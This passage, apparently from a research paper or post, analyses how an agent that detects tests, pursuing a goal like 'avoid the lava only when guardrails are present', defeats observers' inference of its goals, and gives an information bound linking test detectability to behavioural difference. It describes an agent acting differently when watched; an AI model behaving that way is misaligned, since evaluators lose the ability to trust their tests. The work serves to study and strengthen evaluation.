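An agent's ability to detect tests undermines unknown-utility inference. If every test has guardrails, the goals "avoid the lava" and "avoid the lava if there are guardrails, and otherwise take the shortest route" predict the same moves in all of them. An observer that gives simpler goals more weight will infer the first goal, even if the agent has the second. Scoring the inferred goal on held-out trajectories from the same tests won't expose the mistake, and neither will adding environments that also have guardrails. Calibrating on tasks with a known goal could make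 the inference worse, because the observer would learn how the agent plans when it detects a test and assume that it always plans that way.

Santos-Grueiro notes that identifiability results in IRL typically assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how the observer collects the data. An observer could try to restore that assumption by treating the guardrails as part of the state. The agent then has a single fixed policy, but the tests never visit the states where it takes the shortcut.

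The more closely tests resemble ordinary use, the less an agent's behaviour can differ between the two. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. For the lava grid, with tests and ordinary use equally likely, the guardrails carry 0.22 nats, so the bound allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points. The true limit is 50 points, because half of the ordinary layouts look just like tests. If guardrails were equally common in both, they would carry no information, and the agent that takes shortcuts would fall into the lava during tests as well.
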